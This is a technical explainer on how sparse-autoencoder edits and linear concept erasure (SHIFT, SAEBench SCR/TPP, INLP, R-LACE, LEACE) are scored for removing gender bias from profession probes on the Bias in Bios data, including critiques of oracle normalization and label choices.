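A negative score means that the edit made the biased probe worse at predicting profession, as happened with the neuron skyline on Gemma. How negative the score can get depends on the gap between the baseline and the oracle. If an edit damages the representation so badly that the probe gives the same answer for everyone, the probe's accuracy is 50%. The score is then −0.43 with a baseline of 63% and an oracle at 93%, but −4 with a baseline of 86% and an oracle at 95%. A few scores as low as −4 can dominate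 an average.

Uninformative dictionaries score close to zero, as they should. Chanin took a working SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its directions among the latents, so that ablating a latent subtracted an unrelated direction. This lowered the score at a budget of 10 from 0.208 to −0.002. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active latents as the original, also scored −0.002.

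However, an edit can also score zero after greatly changing the probe's predictions. SHIFT on Gemma lost 22.1 points of accuracy on female nurses and male professors. If it had gained only that much on male nurses and female professors, its score would have been 0, even though the probe's output would have matched gender only about 60% of the time, down from 82%. The score measures how well the edited probe predicts profession, so it doesn't reflect a reduction in bias when the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out.

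A score above 1 means the edited probe beat the oracle probe. SHIFT with retraining did so on Pythia, but the difference (93.1% against 93.0%) is far too small to distinguish from a tie. Larger differences are possible because the way the oracle probe is constructed doesn't guarantee that it is the best classifier available.

One reason is that the oracle probe is trained on a limited sample of activations that still contain gender. It has to learn from these examples to ignore gender, and if it still relies slightly on gender, its accuracy suffers. A probe retrained after an edit that removes gender doesn't have this problem.

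There is also a mathematical reason, which would apply even with unlimited data. The edited probe's score for a biography is

$$w \cdot x + c - \sum_{i \in L} \bar f_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

where $L$ is the set of ablated latents and $\bar f_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ over the biography's tokens. The encoder computes each activation with a ReLU, so the sum is not a linear function of $x$. The edited probe can therefore draw distinctions that no linear probe on $x$ can, and even the best possible linear probe would not be an upper bound. In SHIFT, which ablates latents in earlier layers too, the later layers also compute something different from what the oracle probe receives.

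The score is meaningful only if the oracle probe is more accurate than the biased probe. If their accuracies are equal, the score is undefined. If the oracle is less accurate, an edit that improves accuracy gets a negative score. For example, the score is −1 if the biased probe is at 94%, the oracle at 93% and the edited probe at 95%.

### Averages over several pairs of classes

SAEBench averages the score over eight pairs of classes so that it depends less on any one pair. Four are pairs of professions (professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, attorney and teacher), where the spurious signal is gender. The other four are pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, such as software and electronics, where the spurious signal is whether the review is positive or negative.

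Each pair has its own gap, and dividing by it gives more weight per point to pairs with small gaps. Take two made-up SAEs, X and Y, and two pairs of classes, one with a gap of 30 points and one with a gap of 5:

| SAE | Gain, first pair | Gain, second pair | Average score | Total gain divided by total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Y | 15 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Y has the higher average score because its three extra points on the second pair outweigh the nine it loses on the first. Dividing the total gain by the total gap would put X ahead. Neither method is wrong, but averaging the scores gives the most influence to the pairs where the score is least reliable.

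The oracle can also change a ranking this way. If the second pair's oracle were five points more accurate, that pair's gap would be 10, and both SAEs would average 0.45. With an even better oracle, X would have the higher average, although neither SAE had changed.

Real scores differ considerably between datasets. In the test with shuffled directions, Chanin used only the four pairs of professions to save computing time, and the working SAE scored 0.208, compared with 0.287 on the full benchmark. If the benchmark's eight pairs count equally, the four pairs of product categories must have averaged about 0.37.

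### Which oracle to use

SAEBench defines the oracle only as a probe "trained directly on the desired concept", which doesn't specify the training data. Chanin describes it as trained on data without the confound, and Marks and colleagues trained theirs on the balanced set. An oracle could also be trained on a natural sample of biographies, in which most nurses are women. That training could lead it to rely partly on gender, which would probably lower its accuracy on the balanced set. The lower oracle accuracy would then raise the edit's normalized score.

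The effect can be large. For the edit that raised accuracy from 63% to 88.5%, the score depends on the oracle as follows:

| Accuracy of the oracle probe | Score for the same edit |
|---|---|
| 88% | 1.02 |
| 90% | 0.94 |
| 93% | 0.85 |
| 96% | 0.77 |

Balancing also limits the training set to four times the size of the rarest group. If there are only 300 male nurses, the balanced set has at most 1,200 biographies, however many female nurses the full dataset contains. A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights to learn, so more data might well improve it. An oracle trained on too few examples is less accurate, which again raises the edit's score without the edit being any better. One could instead train on all the available biographies and give those from rare groups more weight, but then a few male nurses would strongly influence the result.

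Regularization matters for the same reason. SAEBench adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives weights to zero if they contribute little. This can keep a probe from fitting chance patterns in a small sample, but too strong a penalty also removes useful weights. SAEBench trains its probes for 20 passes through 4,000 texts. The 2024 version of SCR used five passes, and its published settings don't include this penalty. Chanin calls both the penalty and the batch size "load-bearing" for the score. They affect the biased probe as well as the oracle, so the score alone doesn't show which of the two changed. SAEBench's software has default values for each evaluation, which keep scores comparable as long as researchers don't change them.

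The meaning of a score of 1 depends on the oracle's layer. If the oracle uses the same layer as the edit, a score of 1 means that the edited probe does as well as a linear probe trained on unbiased data from that layer. If the oracle uses the model's best layer, even a perfect edit could score below 1, because profession is harder to read off at the edited layer. The same-layer oracle is better for judging an SAE, because an SAE can't add information that its layer lacks. The best-layer oracle is more relevant to someone who just wants a good profession classifier.

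The baseline also depends on the layer. Marks and colleagues picked the Gemma layer with the worst generalization, which widened the gap between the baseline and the oracle and made the score more stable, but their baseline of 67.7% is not typical of the model.

No single oracle suits every purpose, but most of these difficulties are less serious if a paper reports the three accuracies along with the score. Readers can then substitute another oracle, check whether the gap is large enough to trust, and see how well the edited probe performs.

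### Targeted Probe Perturbation, which needs no oracle

Karvonen and colleagues introduced a second test along with SCR, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which works on any text dataset with several classes and doesn't need a spurious signal or a biased set. For each class, TPP trains a probe to tell it from the others, then ablates the latents with the highest attributions for that probe. The attributions are signed, so TPP selects only latents that help the probe.

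Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents of class $i$. The drop in accuracy is $D_{ij} = A_j - A_{i,j}$. If the classes have separate latents, ablating the dentist latents should harm the dentist probe and leave the architect probe alone. In SAEBench, the score is the average drop for the matching probe minus the average drop for the other probes:

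$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i = j} D_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{ij}$$

The 2024 paper uses maxima where SAEBench uses means. Suppose there are three classes and the drops for the matching probes are 30, 20 and 10 points. Of the six other drops, five are 2 points and one is 8. The score is 20 − 3 = 17 points with means and 30 − 8 = 22 points with maxima, because the maxima leave out the two smaller drops for matching probes and the five 2-point drops. Both papers print the differences as $A_{i,j} - A_j$, the reverse of a drop, which would give good SAEs negative scores. Using drops matches Chanin's description and the positive scores that the papers report.

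TPP is a difference in accuracy, so it avoids the instability of dividing by a small gap. On the Gemma SAE with 16,384 latents, Chanin measured 0.037 at a budget of 10, meaning the ablations lowered the matching probe's accuracy by 3.7 points more than the other probes'. But the possible range of TPP depends on the probes' initial accuracy. On evenly split data, a probe that starts at 94% loses 44 points if ablation reduces it to guessing, while one that starts at 84% loses only 34.

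### Does normalizing make scores comparable across models?

In both papers, Karvonen and colleagues write that normalizing allows "fair comparison across different classes and models". But in SAEBench they also report a result that gives reason to doubt this. They trained one set of SAEs on Pythia-1B and another on a copy of the model with its initial random weights. The copy has learned nothing about language, so its SAEs serve as a control. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on SCR, but those from the random model did better on TPP.

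Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy and comparing the two models on SCR or TPP could therefore be misleading. In a related test, probes on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. On the project's website, they give only TPP as an example of the problem.

The warning is easier to justify for TPP, which has no normalization. But a lower starting accuracy does not obviously explain a higher TPP score, since accuracy then has less room to fall. Perhaps more texts lie close to the cutoff in the random model, so a small change reverses more of the probe's answers.

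SCR's normalization should correct for different starting points across models. It partly succeeds, because 0 and 1 have the same definition in every model, but the accuracies behind a given score can be very different. Suppose two models have oracle accuracies of 94% and 84%, and both biased probes start at 60%. A score of 0.85 then means an accuracy of 88.9% in the first model and 80.4% in the second. The edit recovers the same share of the information available in each model, but the first model yields the better classifier. The second model's smaller gap between biased probe and oracle also makes its score more sensitive to errors. A fixed ablation budget may favor small models, since larger ones needed more latents.

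The 2024 paper's comparison of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B has a more basic problem, because the two models were scored on different tasks. The biased probes relied more on gender in Pythia and more on profession in Gemma, so Karvonen and colleagues ablated gender latents in Pythia to improve profession accuracy, and profession latents in Gemma to improve gender accuracy. For professors and nurses, the best SAE on Pythia raised profession accuracy from 72% to 91%, and the best on Gemma raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83%. Both gained 19 points, but if the oracles for both tasks had been at 95%, the scores would have been 0.83 for Pythia and 0.61 for Gemma.

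The Pythia and Gemma scores measure the removal of different concepts, and no choice of denominator can correct for that, so they don't show that gender and profession are easier to separate in Pythia. Much of a typical biography is about the person's work, so profession may well involve more latents than gender, and a fixed budget would then remove less of it. Reversing the task gave Gemma a larger gap between baseline and oracle. With oracles at 95%, improving profession from its baseline of 86% would have left only 9 points to gain, compared with 31 for gender.

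## What can gender and profession labels show, and what do they hide?

Every accuracy in the score depends on labels, as does the ranking of latents, which uses a probe trained on gender labels. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies and labels that most of these experiments use. They searched the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupational title. After keeping the 28 most frequent occupations and removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. The median length is 72 tokens.

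The profession label comes from the title in a biography's first sentence, and classifiers see only the rest. These labels are probably accurate, but they don't always match the text. Someone who teaches nursing at a university may be labeled a professor even though the biography is full of nursing terms. This mismatch may explain some of the 7% of biographies that the Pythia oracle probe got wrong, and removing gender wouldn't fix those errors.

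The gender label comes from pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues reasoned that people usually write their own online biographies in the third person, so the pronouns are likely to reflect how they identify. They say that they can't be sure who wrote each biography and that a binary label leaves out people who are neither men nor women. A later paper that used the dataset, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), treats the pronouns as a substitute for self-identified gender, which nobody had collected.

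### A label that is already in the text

The biographies given to the probes still contain the pronouns that determine the gender label. A probe can therefore predict gender almost perfectly by detecting a few very common words, without any broader representation of gender. An edit that lowers gender accuracy to 50% shows that the probe's output no longer follows the pronouns on average.

Mean-pooling makes these words especially easy to use. In Pythia, a token's vector before the first layer depends only on which token it is. If token $t$ has the vector $e_t$ and occurs $n_t$ times in a biography of $T$ tokens, a probe at this point gives the score

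$$w \cdot x + c = c + \sum_t \frac{n_t}{T}\,(w \cdot e_t)$$

This is a weighted word count. Ablating a latent of the embedding SAE changes $e_t$ by the same amount wherever the token occurs, so removing a "female pronoun" latent is much like replacing "she" with a gender-neutral word throughout the text.

Words other than pronouns also indicate gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and eleven words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone could not predict gender. A classifier based on word counts was right 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network was right 68.2% of the time. The words the network relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother".

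De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently, or may have different specialties within an occupation. Different specialties make it harder to remove gender while keeping profession. If female professors more often work in education and male professors in engineering, a latent for engineering carries information about both gender and profession, and the labels don't show whether it should be removed.

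In another test, De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gendered words in each biography and removed the first name. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-count classifier, 12.2% with one based on averaged word embeddings, and 4.6% with the recurrent network. This measures how much each classifier relies on gendered words. As they point out, it doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, because other things in the biography might then be different too. A balanced set contains biographies of real men and women, so accuracies on it mix the effect of pronouns with these other differences.

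### Deleting words instead of ablating latents

If the gender signal consists mostly of a few words, removing it might not require an SAE. In 2025, a critic of the SHIFT experiment tested this on Pythia-70M, starting with the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues had ablated. Ten of them belong to the SAE at the embeddings. The table shows the results of ablating only these ten or only the other 45, without retraining the probe. The normalized scores use the published accuracies of the biased and oracle probes.

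| Latents ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst group | Score, average | Score, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10 at the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 45 elsewhere | 84% | 58.5% | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The ten embedding latents account for most of the effect of all 55. This agrees with the earlier result of Karvonen and colleagues, who reached 86% with the embeddings alone. They reached 84% with only the SAEs in layers 0 to 4, and 81% with only those in layers 3 and 4.

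The two subsets gain 23.7 and 22.1 points separately but only 26.6 together, so they must be removing largely the same signal. This makes sense if the later gender latents are active mainly because the text contains gendered words. The subsets have about the same average accuracy, but the ten embedding latents do far better on the worst group.

The critic then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the biased set, without using latents. At layer 1, this probe reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

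Word deletion did worse at layer 4, where SHIFT's probe was, reaching only 86.5%, 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining. Perhaps the later layers combine the remaining clues, such as first names and the word "husband", into a stronger gender signal. Someone who just wants a good classifier could use layer 1, but they would have to find out that it is the better layer, and they may not be able to tell this from accuracy on male professors and female nurses.

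For some models, the embeddings alone are also enough, without the layers. On the embeddings of a model other than Pythia, a probe trained on the biased set with gendered words removed reached 92.7%, while the oracle probe reached 89%. Pythia's embeddings worked less well. If the biased probe scored 60%, for example, the oracle-normalized score would be 1.13. The result comes from a single random seed, and the oracle probe was at a disadvantage because its training texts still contained the gendered words.

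Deleting words only from the training texts may not keep a network from attending to them later. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their recurrent network on biographies without gendered words and then gave it biographies that contained them. It put more attention on "she" than a network trained on biographies that included the word. They attribute this to the pretrained word embeddings, which can give a network information about words that never occurred in its own training texts.

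The critic concluded that the biographies are too easy a test for SHIFT, since an SAE that had learned only latents for specific words would pass it. SHIFT does work as intended on this dataset, since retraining didn't bring the bias back. The criticism doesn't show that SHIFT is a bad method, and the critic didn't claim so.

The experiment can't show that ablating latents has any advantage over deleting words. Ablation may work here only because it has the same effect as deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The 84% from the other 45 latents is weak evidence against this, because those latents may respond to the same words. In principle, though, SHIFT doesn't require knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, as word deletion does.

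### Which signal a biased probe learns

The 75% ceiling on the average of a probe's two accuracies is a ceiling of 1.5 on their sum. Writing it out shows how to read off which signal a biased probe has learned. The signals agree in half of the balanced set and conflict in the other half. Let $a$ be the probe's accuracy where they agree, and let $d$ be the share of conflicting biographies on which its output matches the profession. On all other conflicting biographies, the output matches the gender. The accuracies on profession and gender are therefore

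$$P = \frac{a + d}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a + (1 - d)}{2}$$

Adding them gives

$$P + G = a + \tfrac{1}{2} \le 1.5$$

The sum depends only on $a$, and the difference depends only on $d$, because $P - G = d - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

The bound holds for every two-way classifier on balanced data. Biased probes come very close to it because they were trained on biographies where the signals agree. The Pythia oracle probe of Marks and colleagues has a sum of only 1.42. It is right about 92% of the time on biographies where the signals agree, compared with 99% for the biased probe, which can use gender to classify difficult cases correctly.

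The next table applies the formulas to the biased probes of Karvonen and colleagues. The last column is $d$.

| Model and pair | Gender | Profession | Sum | Conflicting biographies where the output matches profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.49 | 45% |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.49 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 72% |
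| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 61% |

On both pairs, the Pythia probes relied more on gender and the Gemma probes more on profession. This may be because a small model represents professions less well but still represents pronouns well. Probes on Pythia-70M were also poor at recognizing product categories in Amazon reviews.

But the model can't be the only cause. Marks and colleagues trained their Gemma probe on the same two professions, and its output matched the profession on only 36% of conflicting biographies. They used layer 22, while Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs at layer 19. Batch size also matters, perhaps because larger batches mean fewer updates. With 4,000 texts and five passes, a batch size of 16 gives 1,250 updates and a batch size of 250 gives 80. A probe trained with so few updates may learn little beyond the stronger signal.

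### When profession is the signal to remove

On Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues ablated profession latents instead of gender latents. For architects and journalists, the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 69% to 94% and lowered profession accuracy from 80% to 55%. On conflicting biographies, the share of outputs that matched the profession fell from 61% to 11%. This is a success under the benchmark's scoring, but the unedited probe would be much better for classifying professions.

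This is a legitimate test of an SAE, because an SAE that separates two signals should let the experimenter remove either one. But it means the experimenter labels a signal "spurious" after seeing which one the probe relies on more.

In SAEBench, the reversal is hard to notice. Karvonen and colleagues state there that the spurious signal is gender for the biographies and sentiment for the Amazon reviews. Chanin also explains SCR with profession as the target and gender as the spurious signal. However, the published results contain scores for two directions. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of results for an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, lists them separately from the main score:

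| Latents ablated | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The main score is always within 0.01 of the direction 2 score. Direction 1 presumably removes gender or sentiment, as the paper describes, and direction 2 does the reverse. The scores fit this reading. The direction 1 score peaks at five latents, as one would expect if a few latents carry most of the gender signal, while the direction 2 score keeps rising up to 50 latents, where it reaches 0.39. The small differences between the main score and the direction 2 score could arise if the software chooses a direction for each pair of classes and usually chooses direction 2.

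If this is right, SAEBench's main SCR score for Gemma mostly measures how well an SAE removes profession and product category. Chanin's score of 0.287 for ten latents, on an SAE of the same size and layer, agrees with the main score here, so it probably measures the same thing. With two latents, direction 1 scores more than twice as high as direction 2, but with 500 latents, direction 1 scores −0.02 and direction 2 scores 0.33. Direction 1 is the one that measures whether an SAE can remove gender from a profession classifier.

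### How Karvonen and colleagues chose the pairs

Karvonen and colleagues required at least 60% accuracy on both signals because a biased probe is useful for this test only if it has learned some of each. If a probe is right 95% of the time on gender and 50% on profession, its weights contain almost nothing about profession. SCR doesn't retrain the probe, so ablating gender would leave it with almost no signal for predicting profession.

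With a sum of 1.5, this rule keeps only probes whose output matches the profession on 20% to 80% of conflicting biographies. It therefore excludes the most heavily biased probes, which people would most want to correct, so a good average SCR score is weak evidence about them. These probes would also need retraining after the edit, as in the last step of SHIFT.

The pairs passed this rule for particular probes, and the same pair can result in a different task with another probe. The Gemma probe of Marks and colleagues, which scored 68% on profession and 82% on gender, would have passed as a gender-biased probe. In the 2024 experiments, the Gemma probe for the same two professions passed as a profession-biased one.

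### Reviews with star ratings

In a biased set of Amazon reviews, all the software reviews might be positive and all the electronics reviews negative. The 2024 paper used four pairs of product categories and two pairs of professions. It left Pythia-70M out of the Amazon test because probes on that model identified the product category too poorly.

The sentiment label comes from the star rating, which the reviewer gives separately from the text. No short list of words determines it, so the word-deletion method would be harder to apply. One would have to remove phrases like "stopped working after a week" as well as words like "great" and "terrible". Many words also signal both sentiment and product category. "Boring", for example, suggests a negative review, but also a book more than a printer. Deleting such words would remove information about the category, and an SAE might do better if it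 had separate latents for the two meanings.

The Amazon reviews are thus a more demanding test of whether latents do more than detect words, although they may still be fairly easy. The name of the dataset Chanin used ends in "1and5", which suggests it contains only one-star and five-star reviews. If so, the test leaves out mixed reviews, where sentiment is hardest to tell from individual words. Comparing SHIFT with word deletion on these reviews, as the critic did on the biographies, would also be useful.

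### Perfect and natural correlation

In the original biographies, gender only partly predicts profession. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) gives counts by gender for each occupation. Its column headings appear to be swapped, since they imply 3,696 male dietitians and 289 female ones. Swapping them back gives 7,747 male and 2,409 female architects, and 10,110 male and 9,896 female journalists.

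Guessing that every man is an architect and every woman a journalist would be right for 76% of the architects and 49% of the journalists among these people, or about 63% of a sample with equal numbers of each profession. In the biased set, the same rule is always right. Marks and colleagues chose this perfect correlation as a worst case, in which the training data contain no counterexamples.

Classifiers trained on the natural data are biased too, but less drastically. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their word-count classifier recognized 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so using it to recruit surgeons would worsen the imbalance. Across occupations, the gap between men and women correlated with the existing imbalance, with coefficients from 0.82 to 0.86 for the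 three types of classifier. When the researchers deleted names and gendered words, the gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the coefficients were still between 0.71 and 0.74.

These remaining gaps are a harder problem than the one in the biased set because they persist after the obvious words are deleted. A score from the biased set doesn't show whether an edit would reduce them. The same score would also be hard to compute reliably for a classifier trained on natural data. The 2,409 female architects in that data push such a classifier to use more than gender, so its accuracy starts closer to the oracle's, and dividing by that smaller difference makes the score less reliable.

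## What does linear concept erasure remove, and when does it take the intended signal too?

Examples of female architects and male nurses matter even more for linear concept erasure than for training a classifier. An eraser is fitted to examples labeled by gender, so if the men and women in them also differ in profession, it removes some of the profession signal too. On the biased set, it removes all of the profession signal that a linear probe could use.

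### Finding the directions to remove

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ to predict gender from the activations.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along $w$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

3. Repeat on the edited activations until no linear classifier beats always guessing the more common gender.

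Each round removes one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds on biographies represented by BERT, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries.

Removing so many directions is likely to damage other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe trained to detect one concept puts some weight on other features, even in a setup designed to favor the concept alone. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings with removing a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages. Removing the single direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed other relations between words less.

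Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, turned the search for directions into a game between two players. One chooses weights $\theta$ to predict the gender $z_n$ of each example, and the other chooses a projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions and makes the prediction as bad as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{P}\;\sum_n \ell\left(z_n,\; \theta \cdot P x_n\right)$$

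This is hard to optimize because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore also allows such averages, which are symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed sum of eigenvalues. It alternates between a gradient step on $\theta$ to lower the loss and one on $P$ to raise it, returning $P$ to the allowed set after each update. On word embeddings, removing one direction with R-LACE lowered a linear gender classifier's accuracy to almost 50%, while the classifier was still above chance after INLP removed 20.

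LEACE needs no iterative training. It computes the eraser directly from averages and covariances.

### Linear guardedness and the LEACE formula

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues say that activations $x$ linearly guard a concept $z$ if no linear predictor of $z$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. As explained earlier, this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. An equivalent condition is that every entry of $x$ has zero covariance with $z$. If $z$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and a share $p$ of the examples are women, then

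$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of women and men. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the averages are equal.

If the loss is convex, replacing every activation with its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. When all classes have the same average, this makes every activation identical, so a constant prediction does at least as well as any linear predictor. If the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers logistic regression's loss below that of the best constant prediction.

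Let $\mu$ be the average of all activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The eraser is

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu)$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\operatorname{Cov}(x, z)$. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. The formula centers the activation, rescales it so that all directions have equal variance, picks out the part correlated with the concept, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result.

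For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies. With $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$,

$$r(x) = x - s(x)\,\delta, \qquad s(x) = \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The linear gender score $s$ averages 1 higher for women than for men, so subtracting $s(x)\,\delta$ makes the two averages equal.

Of all affine maps that achieve zero covariance, LEACE has the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2$, under every norm that comes from an inner product. In the two-value case, shifting each representation along $\delta$ by a linear score closes the gap if the score averages 1 higher for women. The mean squared change is then $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ times the variance of the score. LEACE uses the score with the lowest variance, which is the same score whichever norm is used to measure $\delta$.

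"Smallest" refers to the average distance that activations move. The formula doesn't include profession, so a small change can still remove much of the information a profession probe uses.

The theorem also explains why INLP takes so many rounds. Guarding gender requires removing $\delta$, but INLP removes the weight vector of a trained classifier. The two usually point in different directions because a classifier's weights also depend on how the entries of $x$ correlate.

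### When gender and profession are correlated

Take activations with just two coordinates, $x = (y, z)$. Profession $y$ and gender $z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and their correlation is $r$. The difference between the gender averages is $\delta = (2r, 2)$, because people with $z = 1$ have an average $y$ of $r$. The score works out to $s(x) = z/2$, so

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = (y, z) - \tfrac{z}{2}\,(2r, 2) = (y - rz,\; 0)$$

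The eraser deletes the gender coordinate and also subtracts $rz$ from the profession coordinate. The variance of $y - rz$ is $1 - r^2$, and so is its covariance with $y$. Its correlation with $y$ is therefore

$$\frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

| Correlation $r$ | Examples where the signals agree | $y - rz$ where they agree | $y - rz$ where they conflict | Correlation with profession |
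|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ±1 | ±1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 95% | ±0.1 | ±1.9 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | no examples | 0 |

For any $r$ below 1, $y - rz$ has the same sign as $y$, so without noise a threshold at zero still recovers profession perfectly. Now suppose the first coordinate also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before the edit, its sign gives the right profession 97.7% of the time. After an edit fitted at $r = 0.9$, it is right 58% of the time where gender and profession agree and almost always where they conflict, which averages 79% on a balanced set. The worst groups are now the ones where gender and profession agree, whereas a biased probe does worst where they conflict.

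At $r = 1$ nothing is left, and the same is true of real activations from the biased set. Every man there is a professor and every woman a nurse, so making the average activations for men and women equal also makes those for professors and nurses equal. By the theorem, no linear probe can then predict profession from these data better than a constant guess, so retraining the probe, which helped SHIFT so much, can't help. A male nurse's activation might still be informative after the edit, but the biased set contains no male nurses for a probe to learn from.

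INLP can do even worse on the two-coordinate example. A least-squares gender classifier puts all its weight on $z$, so the first round removes only $z$. But $y$ still predicts gender whenever $r$ is above 0, so the second round removes $y$. Ravfogel and colleagues used a refinement in 2020 that avoids this by training each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. Because $y$ is constant within a profession, INLP then removes only $z$. The refinement can't work on the biased set because it requires both genders in each profession.

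The simplest remedy is to fit the eraser on data where gender and profession are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), since LEACE then leaves $y$ intact. This requires some of the counterexamples that SHIFT does not use, although the eraser's formula uses only their gender labels.

### Why no global eraser avoids the problem

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that the conflict doesn't depend on how one constructs the eraser. Suppose a linear profession score contains no information about gender beyond what profession implies. Male and female nurses then have the same average score, and so do male and female professors. If nurses score $d$ higher than professors on average, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, women score $0.6d$ higher than men overall. Guarding gender requires this difference to be zero, so either $d$ is zero and the profession signal is gone, or men and women in the same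 profession must have different average scores.

The same conflict applies to nonlinear methods. When gender and profession are associated, an edit can make activations fully independent of gender and keep some information about profession only if the activations still carry information about gender among people in the same profession.

The paper tests this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The intended signal is a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

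| | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's score by 0.176, and 73% of this drop came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. Collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without, as expected from the two-coordinate example. The neural network's score fell very little, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still there in a form that linear probes couldn't use.

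Task-conditional LEACE removes only the differences between people with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. It recovered about three quarters of the linear probe's loss and left about as much tube information within each diagnosis as LEACE did. However, it doesn't guard the attribute globally, and like the refinement of INLP, it needs examples of every combination of diagnosis and tube status.

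When associations are weaker, there is much less room for improvement. Across 85 pairs of face attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, comparisons between groups lowered the linear probe's score by only 0.011 to 0.014 on average after LEACE. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, they lowered it by 0.031 to 0.039.

### Results on the biographies from 2020 to 2023

The three original papers tested their methods on *Bias in Bios*, with its natural mix of men and women in 28 professions. They took activations from BERT's last layer without fine-tuning it, erased gender, and used a linear classifier to predict profession. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is small and old and later work has used stronger tests.

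For each profession, the papers measure bias as the difference between the shares of its female and male members that the classifier recognizes. The gap in the table is the root mean square of this difference over all professions. The last column is the correlation between this difference and the profession's share of women.

| Edit | Profession accuracy | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
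| INLP, 300 rounds (2020) | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction (2022) | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 | 0.813 → 0.680 |
| INLP, 100 directions (2022) | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 | 0.813 → 0.604 |
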